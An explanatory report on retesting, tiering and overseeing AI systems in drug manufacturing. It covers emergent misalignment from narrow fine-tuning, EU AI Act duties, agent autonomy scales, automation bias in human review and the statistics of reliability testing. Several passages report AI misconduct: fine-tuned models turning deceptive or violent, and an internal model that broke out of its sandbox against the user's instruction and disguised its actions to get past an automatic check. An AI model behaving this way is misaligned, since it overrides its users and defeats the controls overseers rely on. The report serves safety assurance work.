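The models in the 2023 study became more willing to help with harmful requests. In 2025, a team led by Jan Betley found that a narrow fine-tune could also produce harmful answers to harmless questions. The team trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

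How often the model gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

Other researchers soon produced the effect with different data. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work in which fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations misaligned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Training even a very small add-on to the parameters was enough to cause the misalignment.

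Repairing one behaviour doesn't necessarily repair the others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and cut its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs. One version raised the honesty score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of answers were still misaligned, which a retest of honesty alone would not have shown.

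Few companies would deliberately train a model on dangerous advice, but a manufacturer could train one on bad advice by accident if its old deviation records include hasty conclusions of "no effect on the product" that someone later overturned. The experiments used datasets built around bad examples, so they don't show how much harm a small share of careless records would do.

### How common is it?

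Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, and another model scored the results from 0 to 10. One sentence was about what the speaker would do if someone betrayed them. The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code version described a confrontation with a gun.

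The researchers ran the experiment twice on each open model, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. Only two of the 12 models became significantly misaligned both times, and three more did so once. This may be the study's most useful result for an organisation choosing what to retest. The same data and recipe can produce one model that passes and another that fails, so each retrained version needs its own test.

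The two models that failed both times were the largest instruction-trained ones, with more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models generally showed bigger effects. But Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size when they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, and the largest average shift was in a model with 14 billion parameters. The results are compatible, because Domingues's team tested nothing above 70 billion parameters and used a wider range of data. Training data seems to matter a great deal. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched it from insecure code to reckless medical advice, all 12 of their models became misaligned. So a company can't assume that a small model is safe to fine-tune.

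Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If *r* is the share of answers showing a behaviour, the shift is

Δ = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

For example, if the share of discriminatory answers rises from 10% to 28%, the shift is 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20. The average shift was 0.565 for the most affected model and 0.001 for the least affected. The researchers suspect that their method trained only part of the least affected model's unusual architecture, so another method might change the model more.

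A single misalignment score can miss such shifts. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of zero on Betley's eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on one dataset of bad mathematics answers also produced a score of zero but shifted deception by 0.31.

For 12 of the datasets, the study's team trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the average shift in these models was near zero. This doesn't overturn the 2023 finding, which involved different models, data and tests, but it suggests that companies have good reason to check the answers in their training data.

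### Remedies and their limits

Stopping training early can help avoid misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein tested versions saved during training and found that models often learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93.3% of the task skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment yet. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early could avoid significant misalignment and keep at least 90% of the skill.

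OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of its task performance and lost 76.5% of the misalignment.

They conclude that emergent misalignment is avoidable, but their medical results don't fully support this. In those results, misalignment appeared about 39% of the way through learning the task, and they could never avoid it while keeping 90% of the skill. They also call a version safe if they found no statistically significant worsening, so they could have missed a small one.

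Some remedies hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which models given such remedies passed standard tests but misbehaved when particular cues appeared in the prompt. A retest should therefore use varied contexts, including some that resemble the training data.

### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version. In guidelines published on 18 July, the European Commission (2025) said this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train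 the original.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. A modifier that becomes the new provider needs to document only the modification. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the extra duties for such models.

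The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

An example shows how exceptional this is. Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters about the same, so under the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the difference in training compute depends only on the number of tokens. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 5,400 examples of 500 tokens each, or 2.7 million tokens. The original model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, like one of the Commission's sample models.

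2.7 × 10⁶ / (1.8 × 10¹³) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

The threshold is about 0.33, so this fine-tune is roughly two million times too small to reach it, and the company would need more than 6 trillion tokens to do so. Yet 5,400 examples were enough to put DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment score 3 to 4.4 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than that of its counterpart trained on secure code.

A company can estimate computation before training, as with the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission also argues that a modification this large is likely to change the model significantly and use a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. It made the threshold relative because the same training data requires more computation on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

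The criterion does not account for what the new data contains, which is a weakness. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who advised on the guidelines, say that only experiments can establish how well computation predicts a change in behaviour, and that this depends on the training method. Removing a skill from a model is also much easier than adding one. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, object that other kinds of modification can have a significant impact with little computation.

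The one-third criterion is reasonable for deciding who must write a model's legal documentation, because it spares thousands of small modifiers, but it would be a bad rule for deciding who should retest. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the criterion also leaves no one clearly responsible for updating the documentation after a smaller modification. The guidelines seem to leave this to the original provider, which may know nothing about the change.

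Other duties can apply to the finished system. According to the European Commission, a substantial modification of a high-risk system may require a new conformity assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that using a system for a new purpose can move it into a higher risk tier, even without further training.

Endal and colleagues describe a company that sells chatbots built on GPT-4 with its own prompts and document search. The company concluded that it was not a model provider but decided to keep technical documentation anyway. This precaution takes little extra work, since the company's developers need most of that information themselves.

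### A retest plan for three changes

Suppose the drug company first runs its deviation assistant on an unmodified language model. It has the supplier's test results and has scored the assistant's drafts for 200 past deviations against answers that experts agreed on. The company now wants to limit drafts to 150 words, add a tool that reads the temperature log, and fine-tune the model on 5,400 past assessments. It should test each change separately before combining them, so it can tell which change caused any problem.

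| Earlier evidence | 150-word prompt | Temperature-log tool | Fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's tests of the model | Reuse for abilities; spot-check safety behaviour | Reuse for abilities; spot-check safety behaviour | Use only as a baseline |
| Scores on the 200 deviations | Rerun all | Rerun temperature cases and a sample of the rest | Rerun all, using cases kept out of training |
| Tests of access rights and logging | Reuse | Reuse for existing functions; test the tool's access | Reuse if the surrounding software is unchanged |
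| Checks of how reviewers handle drafts | Repeat, since shorter drafts may hide omissions | Add drafts with wrong readings | Repeat |

The new prompt's word limit affects every draft, so the company can't restrict the retest to a few types of deviation. It should also compare the old and new drafts case by case. Even if both versions get 180 of the 200 cases right, the new prompt may have fixed 12 and broken 12 others. The broken ones might all omit how long the cold store was warm. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare broad abilities when deciding whether a general-purpose model counts as new, but a company with one narrow use has more reason to compare individual answers.

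Most of the new tests for the tool concern the log. The company checks that the assistant queries the log for the right cold store and hours, and that it says in its draft when the log was unavailable. An engineer can confirm by conventional means that the tool's account has no permission to change records, and that result holds however the model behaves. The sample of unrelated cases is still necessary because the tool's description becomes part of the model's input. If the company later lets the assistant place holds, it has to reconsider the tier itself, because both the system's action autonomy and the consequence of an error will have changed.

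To assess the fine-tuned model, the company can reuse its 200 test cases but not their earlier scores. It must first remove those cases from the training data. It then runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same cases, and adds separate tests of honesty, harmful advice, discrimination and general ability on subjects unrelated to manufacturing. The original model's results can help the company decide what to check first. Zhang and colleagues found tentative signs that questions with poor alignment scores before fine-tuning also tended to have poor scores afterwards, but this pattern is too weak to justify skipping the other questions.

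The company should save several versions during training and test those too. If the final version writes better assessments but is less truthful, the company can go back to an earlier one or clean the data and train again. It could also keep the original model, improve the prompt, and still use the supplier's evidence about the model's abilities.

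## AI agents: levels of autonomy and the value of human approval

A company that lets a language model take actions has to decide which ones the model may take alone. Companies often assume that an agent can go in a lower assurance tier if a person approves its important actions. How safe that is depends on how many of the agent's mistakes the person would catch, which the usual scales of autonomy don't measure.

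### What the autonomy scales measure

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far a developer designs an agent to work without the user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role. The right-hand column applies the levels to the agent that investigates deviations in a medicines factory.

| Level | User's role | How an investigation would run |
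|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The investigator plans the work and asks the agent for individual searches |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the investigator can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads, but asks the investigator for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the investigator can only watch or switch it off |

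Feng and colleagues describe one agent, with the same model and tools, working at all five levels. They conclude that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

An earlier scale by Morris and colleagues links autonomy to ability instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, explains that Morris's team expects more capable AI to make higher levels of autonomy possible. The two scales also use "consultant" for opposite arrangements. At Morris's level 2, "AI as a consultant", the AI helps only when a person calls on it. At level 3 of the newer scale, the user is the consultant and the agent is in charge.

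Both scales put each system at a single level. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this hides too much. People may take "Level 1" to mean low risk, even if the system works in a fast-changing setting where its operator would struggle to keep it safe. The levels also differ between industries. A Level 3 car has a person ready to take over, but under one maritime scale a Level 3 ship does not. INSYTE instead grades a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions and plots the results on a radar chart.

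| Dimension | Level 0 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Engineers wrote every requirement as a rule | Engineers mostly gave it high-level goals |
| Adaptiveness | Works only if nothing changes | Adapts to many foreseen changes and some unforeseen ones, and learns from them |
| Breadth | One type of task | Many types of task, with variants |
| Depth | One routine step | Many very complex steps |
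| Environmental diversity | Nothing else in the environment | No limit on what it may meet |
| Environmental dynamism | Almost no change | Change that is, for example, both frequent and fast |
| Independence from intervention | Needs constant human input | Needs none in any intended setting |
| Independence from oversight | Needs constant monitoring | People review it only after an accident or incident |

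The last two rows rate human intervention and monitoring separately. A system that needs almost no intervention may still need close monitoring, perhaps because the law requires it. INSYTE also distinguishes software that informs a decision (level 1 for intervention) from software that directs one (level 2), much as the FDA does for production software.

INSYTE allows 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, combinations of levels, so it describes systems well but can't serve as a set of tiers by itself. Sixteen people from research and industry tried it in two rounds, mainly to judge whether it was usable and useful. Their trials don't show whether a system's levels predict how often it fails. INSYTE also has no dimension for consequence, so an agent that schedules meetings and one that schedules surgery could have the same levels.

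Measuring an agent's level is harder than defining it. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent will operate, with a given model, set of tools and setting. A tester would first run the agent without help, then gradually add user involvement until it passed enough tasks. The least help it needed would determine its level. But this makes the level depend on ability again, because a very capable agent would pass alone and count as level 5 even if its developer had built it to ask before every step. A tester who wants to confirm that an agent asks for approval needs to look for cases where it should have asked and didn't.

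### Singapore's framework and later official guidance

Singapore's government launched a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the country's infocomm and media authority, published the current version, 1.5, as *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May after receiving feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance and doesn't assign tiers.

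IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the actions that its tools and permissions allow. For example, a coding agent that can search and read any file without asking but cannot change anything has more autonomy and a smaller action-space than one that can change files but needs approval at each step.

Companies then assess impact and likelihood separately. Impact depends on the field of use, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change records, and whether anyone can reverse those changes. Likelihood depends on autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to untrusted data, and reliance on outside suppliers.

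In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore automation company, turned these factors into tiers. It scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
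| 2 | 30% | Account updates, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

These tiers limit what the agent can do but don't specify the evidence it needs. Limits and evidence can substitute for each other, and Dayos says it will reconsider some Tier 3 actions as safeguards improve. The weak point is Tier 1, which Dayos considers fully reversible. If the agent gives access to the wrong person, an administrator can cancel it but can't recover what that person has already copied, and an audit every two weeks may leave plenty of time for copying.

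Cybersecurity agencies have also linked controls to autonomy. In May 2026, six agencies from five countries advised organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to dig.watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August, pending formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the first step as deciding how much autonomy the agent needs. An agent can suggest actions, act with a person approving each step, or act alone, and the controls should get stronger as its autonomy increases. The NCSC also advises organisations not to rely on the model's built-in safety features.

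Financial regulators have been less sure about human review. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets global standards, suggested that overall accountability mattered more than having a person in the loop. The FSB's final guidance in October nonetheless called for more human oversight of agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the guidance says firms should set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped an earlier recommendation to treat AI as "virtual employees", according to 金融界's *全球金融监管标准制定机构呼吁：银行、企业要加强对AI智能体的人工监管* (2026). Approval triggers are compatible with overall accountability, because a manager can be accountable for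 an agent without approving everything it does.

### Access, reversibility and length of task

Autonomy is only one of the properties that determine how much damage an agent can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator. It is highly autonomous but nearly harmless. The deviation agent shows how four properties can vary separately.

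| Property | Safer version | Riskier version |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to act | Follows a written procedure | Chooses its own steps |
| Access to tools | Reads deviation records | Changes the status of batches |
| Reversibility | Places a hold, which a person can lift | Lifts a hold, after which the batch leaves the factory |
| Length of task | A person checks after five steps | A person checks after 500 steps |

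Each property needs a different control. A company can limit access by removing permissions. IMDA prefers this to writing instructions in a prompt, which a model may not follow. Reversibility depends on time as well as on the software. Someone can cancel a mistaken release of medicine in the first hour, but not after a hospital has used it.

A longer task gives an AI agent more chances to go wrong before anyone checks its work, even if each step is harmless on its own.

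### How failures add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.99, and a mistake at one step has no effect on the others. The chance that every step succeeds is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time makes at least one mistake in almost two out of three 100-step tasks. To complete 90% of these tasks without a mistake, it would have to get each step right with probability 0.9¹ᐟ¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99895, or make about one mistake in 950 steps.

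Real steps aren't independent. Some tasks are harder than others, so mistakes cluster. If half of the tasks have a success rate of 0.999 per step and the other half 0.981, the average is still 0.99, but the share of tasks without a mistake is

½ × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + ½ × 0.981¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53

This is better than 37%, but it combines about 90% for the easy tasks with 15% for the hard ones. A company that happened to test mostly easy tasks would get a badly misleading result.

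An agent may also become less reliable as a task goes on, which short tests can't reveal. Suppose it fails on 0.5% of the first 50 steps and 1.5% of the next 50. A tester who ran only the first half would predict a 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61 chance of completing all 100 steps without a failure, but the actual chance is 0.995⁵⁰ × 0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 0.37.

One mistake can also cause others. IMDA's example is a supply-chain agent that invents a stock figure and then orders far too much or too little. The strict count already treats the run as failed after the first mistake, so the later ones don't change the 37%, but they do make the result more expensive.

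Recovery works in the other direction. If the agent notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes, the rate of uncorrected mistakes falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 of tasks end well. But the agent can repair only what is reversible. If a fifth of its mistakes are permanent, and it repairs 90% of the rest, the uncorrected rate is

0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.0028

and about 76% of tasks end well. Even perfect repair of the reversible mistakes would bring this only to 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. At that point, putting a person in front of the permanent actions would help more than making the agent better at fixing its own errors.

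Some companies build recovery into the system. Cyber Sierra, another company in IMDA's case studies, has an agent that fills in security questionnaires. A second model and a set of automatic scores check each answer, and the system stops the agent after three failed attempts. The limit is sensible because an agent with unlimited retries will sometimes find a wrong answer that passes the checks.

### What long-running use revealed

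Persistence helps an AI agent get past a broken link, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is a safety control. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in ways the company's evaluations had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their isolated environment, but this one often looked for a way round them.

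In one case, the user had told the model to report its results only inside the company, but a public project's instructions asked contributors to post theirs publicly. The model followed the project's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolation so that it could post its results. In another case, an automatic check blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result.

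Dayos's tiers and most approval systems are vulnerable to this problem, because a person who sees one request at a time may never see what the requests are meant to achieve together.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for the user to review. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

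To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low severity. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because OpenAI gave no catch rate, it already knew about the situations, and the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour. One missed command would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out first. An aviation or device engineer would classify that failure by its potential consequences rather than its actual ones.

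OpenAI's main conclusion is that testing before deployment must be combined with limited, monitored use that can be stopped. Some of the evidence for an agent's tier can therefore come only from real use. A company could start the deviation agent on a few investigations with read-only access, review complete runs, and then let it place holds. The company would learn how the agent handles long tasks while its mistakes could still do little harm.

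### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when something looked wrong.

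Watching an agent and stopping it when necessary may be better supervision than approving every action, but only if the person is paying attention and the agent is slow enough to stop. This approach suits code that a programmer can revert, but would be much less suitable for lifting holds.

The same study examined actions by agents that outside developers had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of the actions appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These percentages are estimates, because Anthropic used a model to classify the actions and could not see their full context. If the estimates are roughly right, a company could require careful approval of every irreversible action without asking for many approvals.

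Approval systems often send users many requests. Anthropic reported in a 2026 article on Claude Code's automatic mode that users approved 93% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove users were careless, because most requests may have been harmless. But someone who has approved the last 50 requests has little reason to expect a problem with the next one.

In another of IMDA's case studies, Tencent tries to reduce how often users must approve its coding agent's actions. The agent can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a given command can be permanent for a project. If a later command looks suspicious, the system requires approval again. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, which speeds up review but leaves the reviewer relying on the system's own account of them.

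### Does approval justify a lower tier?

Medicine offers good evidence on whether people catch a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

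| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. Even the most experienced group correctly graded fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Everyone could see the mammogram they were grading, so access to the evidence was not enough to prevent these errors.

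Explanations may not help people catch AI errors much either. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. The cases were online, so clinicians might do better with a patient in the room, or worse if they were busier.

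There is less evidence on approving an agent's actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al., 2025) studied 248 people using language-model agents for six everyday tasks in a simulation, including booking flights and paying by credit card. It varied how much the users took part in planning and in carrying out the steps. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users were involved where necessary, but people easily trusted plans that merely looked plausible. Approving a plan in advance is therefore a weak safeguard if nobody checks its facts.

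A rough calculation shows how good review would have to be to justify a lower tier. Suppose 2% of the deviation agent's proposals to lift a hold are wrong, and a company's next tier down is for systems that make a tenth as many uncorrected mistakes. The reviewer must then catch 90% of the wrong proposals, to bring the rate down to 0.2%. A reviewer who caught 45.5% of them, the share of wrong suggestions that the most experienced radiologists overcame, would leave

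0.02 × (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1%. At 19.8%, the rate would be 1.6%. Judging a deviation is not reading a mammogram, and the company's own reviewers might do much better. But it can't know that until it has tested them.

Feng and colleagues note that, on their own scale, an agent that needs approval poses a similar risk to a fully autonomous one if it could cause the same harm after a single click. They also warn that an agent with goals of its own could take advantage of an inattentive approver to gain more freedom.

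A company should set the tier as if its process had no human approval step, as IMDRF recommends for safeguards in general. It should then treat the reviewer as a safeguard that needs its own evidence. If that evidence shows that the reviewer catches 90% of serious errors, the company can reduce other testing.

Review can also make results worse, because people sometimes overrule a correct answer. Feng and colleagues suggest that this could happen when the information is too complex for the user to follow. If the reviewer also rejected 3% of correct proposals, the factory would delay good batches more often than the agent alone would have released bad ones. The added safety may justify those delays, but the company should know about them.

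### When review does reduce risk

A reviewer needs enough time to consider each request. If an agent asks for 300 approvals a day and each needs two minutes, reviewing them takes ten hours. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale. It recommends asking for approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when the agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its normal work.

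The reviewer must also be able to recognise a mistake. IMDA warns that people who use agents to write software may lack the skill to judge the code. It recommends training reviewers on typical failures, such as reliance on an outdated policy. The mammography results support this emphasis on expertise but also show its limits.

Independent information probably matters most when the agent's account is fluent. An investigator who reads only the agent's summary can't see that it left out the cold store's temperature log, and is more likely to notice the omission after opening the log and forming a view before seeing the recommendation. This takes longer, so a company might require it only for lifting holds and let the agent place them with a simpler check.

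The timing of the review affects how far an error can spread. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth. A person checks the extracted financial data before the final review and can catch a misread tax return before it affects the whole memo.

To find out whether review is working, IMDA suggests tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they override the agent. These numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches every mistake, the override rate is 1%, the same as for a careless reviewer who rejects one request in 100 at random. Planting errors is a clearer test. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 false proposals mixed in with their ordinary work, review is stopping about 40% of such errors.

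Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse, and the refusal must be binding. A supervisor with a shipment waiting may pressure the reviewer, so the company should protect the reviewer's decision and the software should enforce it. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask. It also recommends blocking the action if the approver can't be reached. For the deviation agent, an unanswered request would leave the hold in place, so the factory would need a deputy on call in case patients were waiting for the medicine.

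## How much testing a tier's claim requires

The rarer a company claims a failure is, the more tests it needs to support the claim. A short calculation gives the number of tests and shows which claims would need more than a company could run.

### The rule of three

Suppose the drug company wants to claim that its vial classifier misses fewer than one cracked vial in 1,000. It runs *n* cracked vials past the camera, and the classifier catches them all. If the classifier's true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The company picks *n* so that this chance is only 5%:

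(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. After *n* trials without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. This means a classifier with a miss rate of *p* or worse would fail the test at least 95% of the time.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
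|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The global bank's evaluation method required at least 100 graded outputs at its lowest level. Even a perfect score on 100 outputs rules out only error rates above about 3%.

A classifier that misses only one cracked vial in 10,000, ten times better than the claim, still has about a 26% chance of failing the test (1 − 0.9999²⁹⁹⁵). The company could allow one miss, but it would then need about 4.7/p trials, or 4,740 vials. Allowing two would take about 6,300. It has to choose before testing starts, because adding vials until the result looks good would make the 95% figure wrong. If it retrains the classifier to fix a miss, it has a new model and has to restart the test. Similarly, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that, for conventional software,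 fixing ten failures found in 10,000 hours is not equivalent to 10,000 hours without a failure.

Making the claim for each subgroup requires more vials. If 5% of the 2,995 vials have hairline cracks, the test includes about 150 of them, which is only enough to rule out miss rates above 2% for that subgroup. To make the one-in-1,000 claim separately for five kinds of crack, the company needs 5 × 2,995 = 14,975 vials. If it wants 95% confidence that all five claims are true, it can test each at 99% confidence, which takes 4,603 vials per kind, or 23,015 in total.

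### What the calculation assumes

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the inputs are representative of real use, and that someone notices every failure.

If a test uses 100 photographs of each of 30 cracked vials, the 3,000 results are much closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000. Software with a memory can also break the assumption of independence. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that works 65,535 times and fails the next time, when its counter returns to zero. They accept that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock that stores nothing. A frozen classifier that judges each photograph separately is fairly similar to that interlock, unlike an agent that keeps notes and changes databases.

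Representative inputs can be hard to get. If one vial in 1,000 is cracked, the company would have to examine about three million vials from ordinary production to find 2,995 cracked ones. It could crack some deliberately, but those cracks may look different from ones that occur in production. Conditions can also change after the test. In another of Daniels and Tudor's examples, a program that mishandles 29 February runs correctly for 35,040 hours from March 2016, then fails on 29 February 2020.

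If the people checking the results notice only half of the failures, the company needs twice as many trials, or 6/p. This matters more for the assistant that drafts deviation assessments than for the vial classifier, because omissions are easier to overlook than cracks.

### Safety integrity levels

In the functional safety standard IEC 61508, each of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) covers a tenfold band of failure rates. The standard uses the chance of failure each time a function has to act for those that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and dangerous failures per hour for those in frequent or continuous use. The table gives the bands and the failure-free history that an annex to the standard specifies for existing software at 95% confidence, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them.

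| SIL | Chance of failure per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

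These numbers come from applying the rule of three to the stricter end of each band. Each higher level takes ten times as much testing. A company might manage 300,000 simulated emergencies on a fast computer, but the three million hours needed for even the lowest level is about 340 years. The annex is advisory. Unlike these levels, aviation's development assurance levels have no failure rates attached.

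### Why testing can't demonstrate the rarest failures

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, set out the classic argument. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing and an observer knows nothing else about it. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. For even odds that a system will run another billion hours without failure, an observer must therefore first see it run a billion hours without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put that testing time at around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

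Littlewood and Strigini point out that even if a system meets a requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the overall risk is higher.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because the most common faults appear first and the rest take longer to find. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6 times while total testing time rose nearly 12 times. A developer's good record is also limited evidence. If a method has succeeded in all n projects where it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12.

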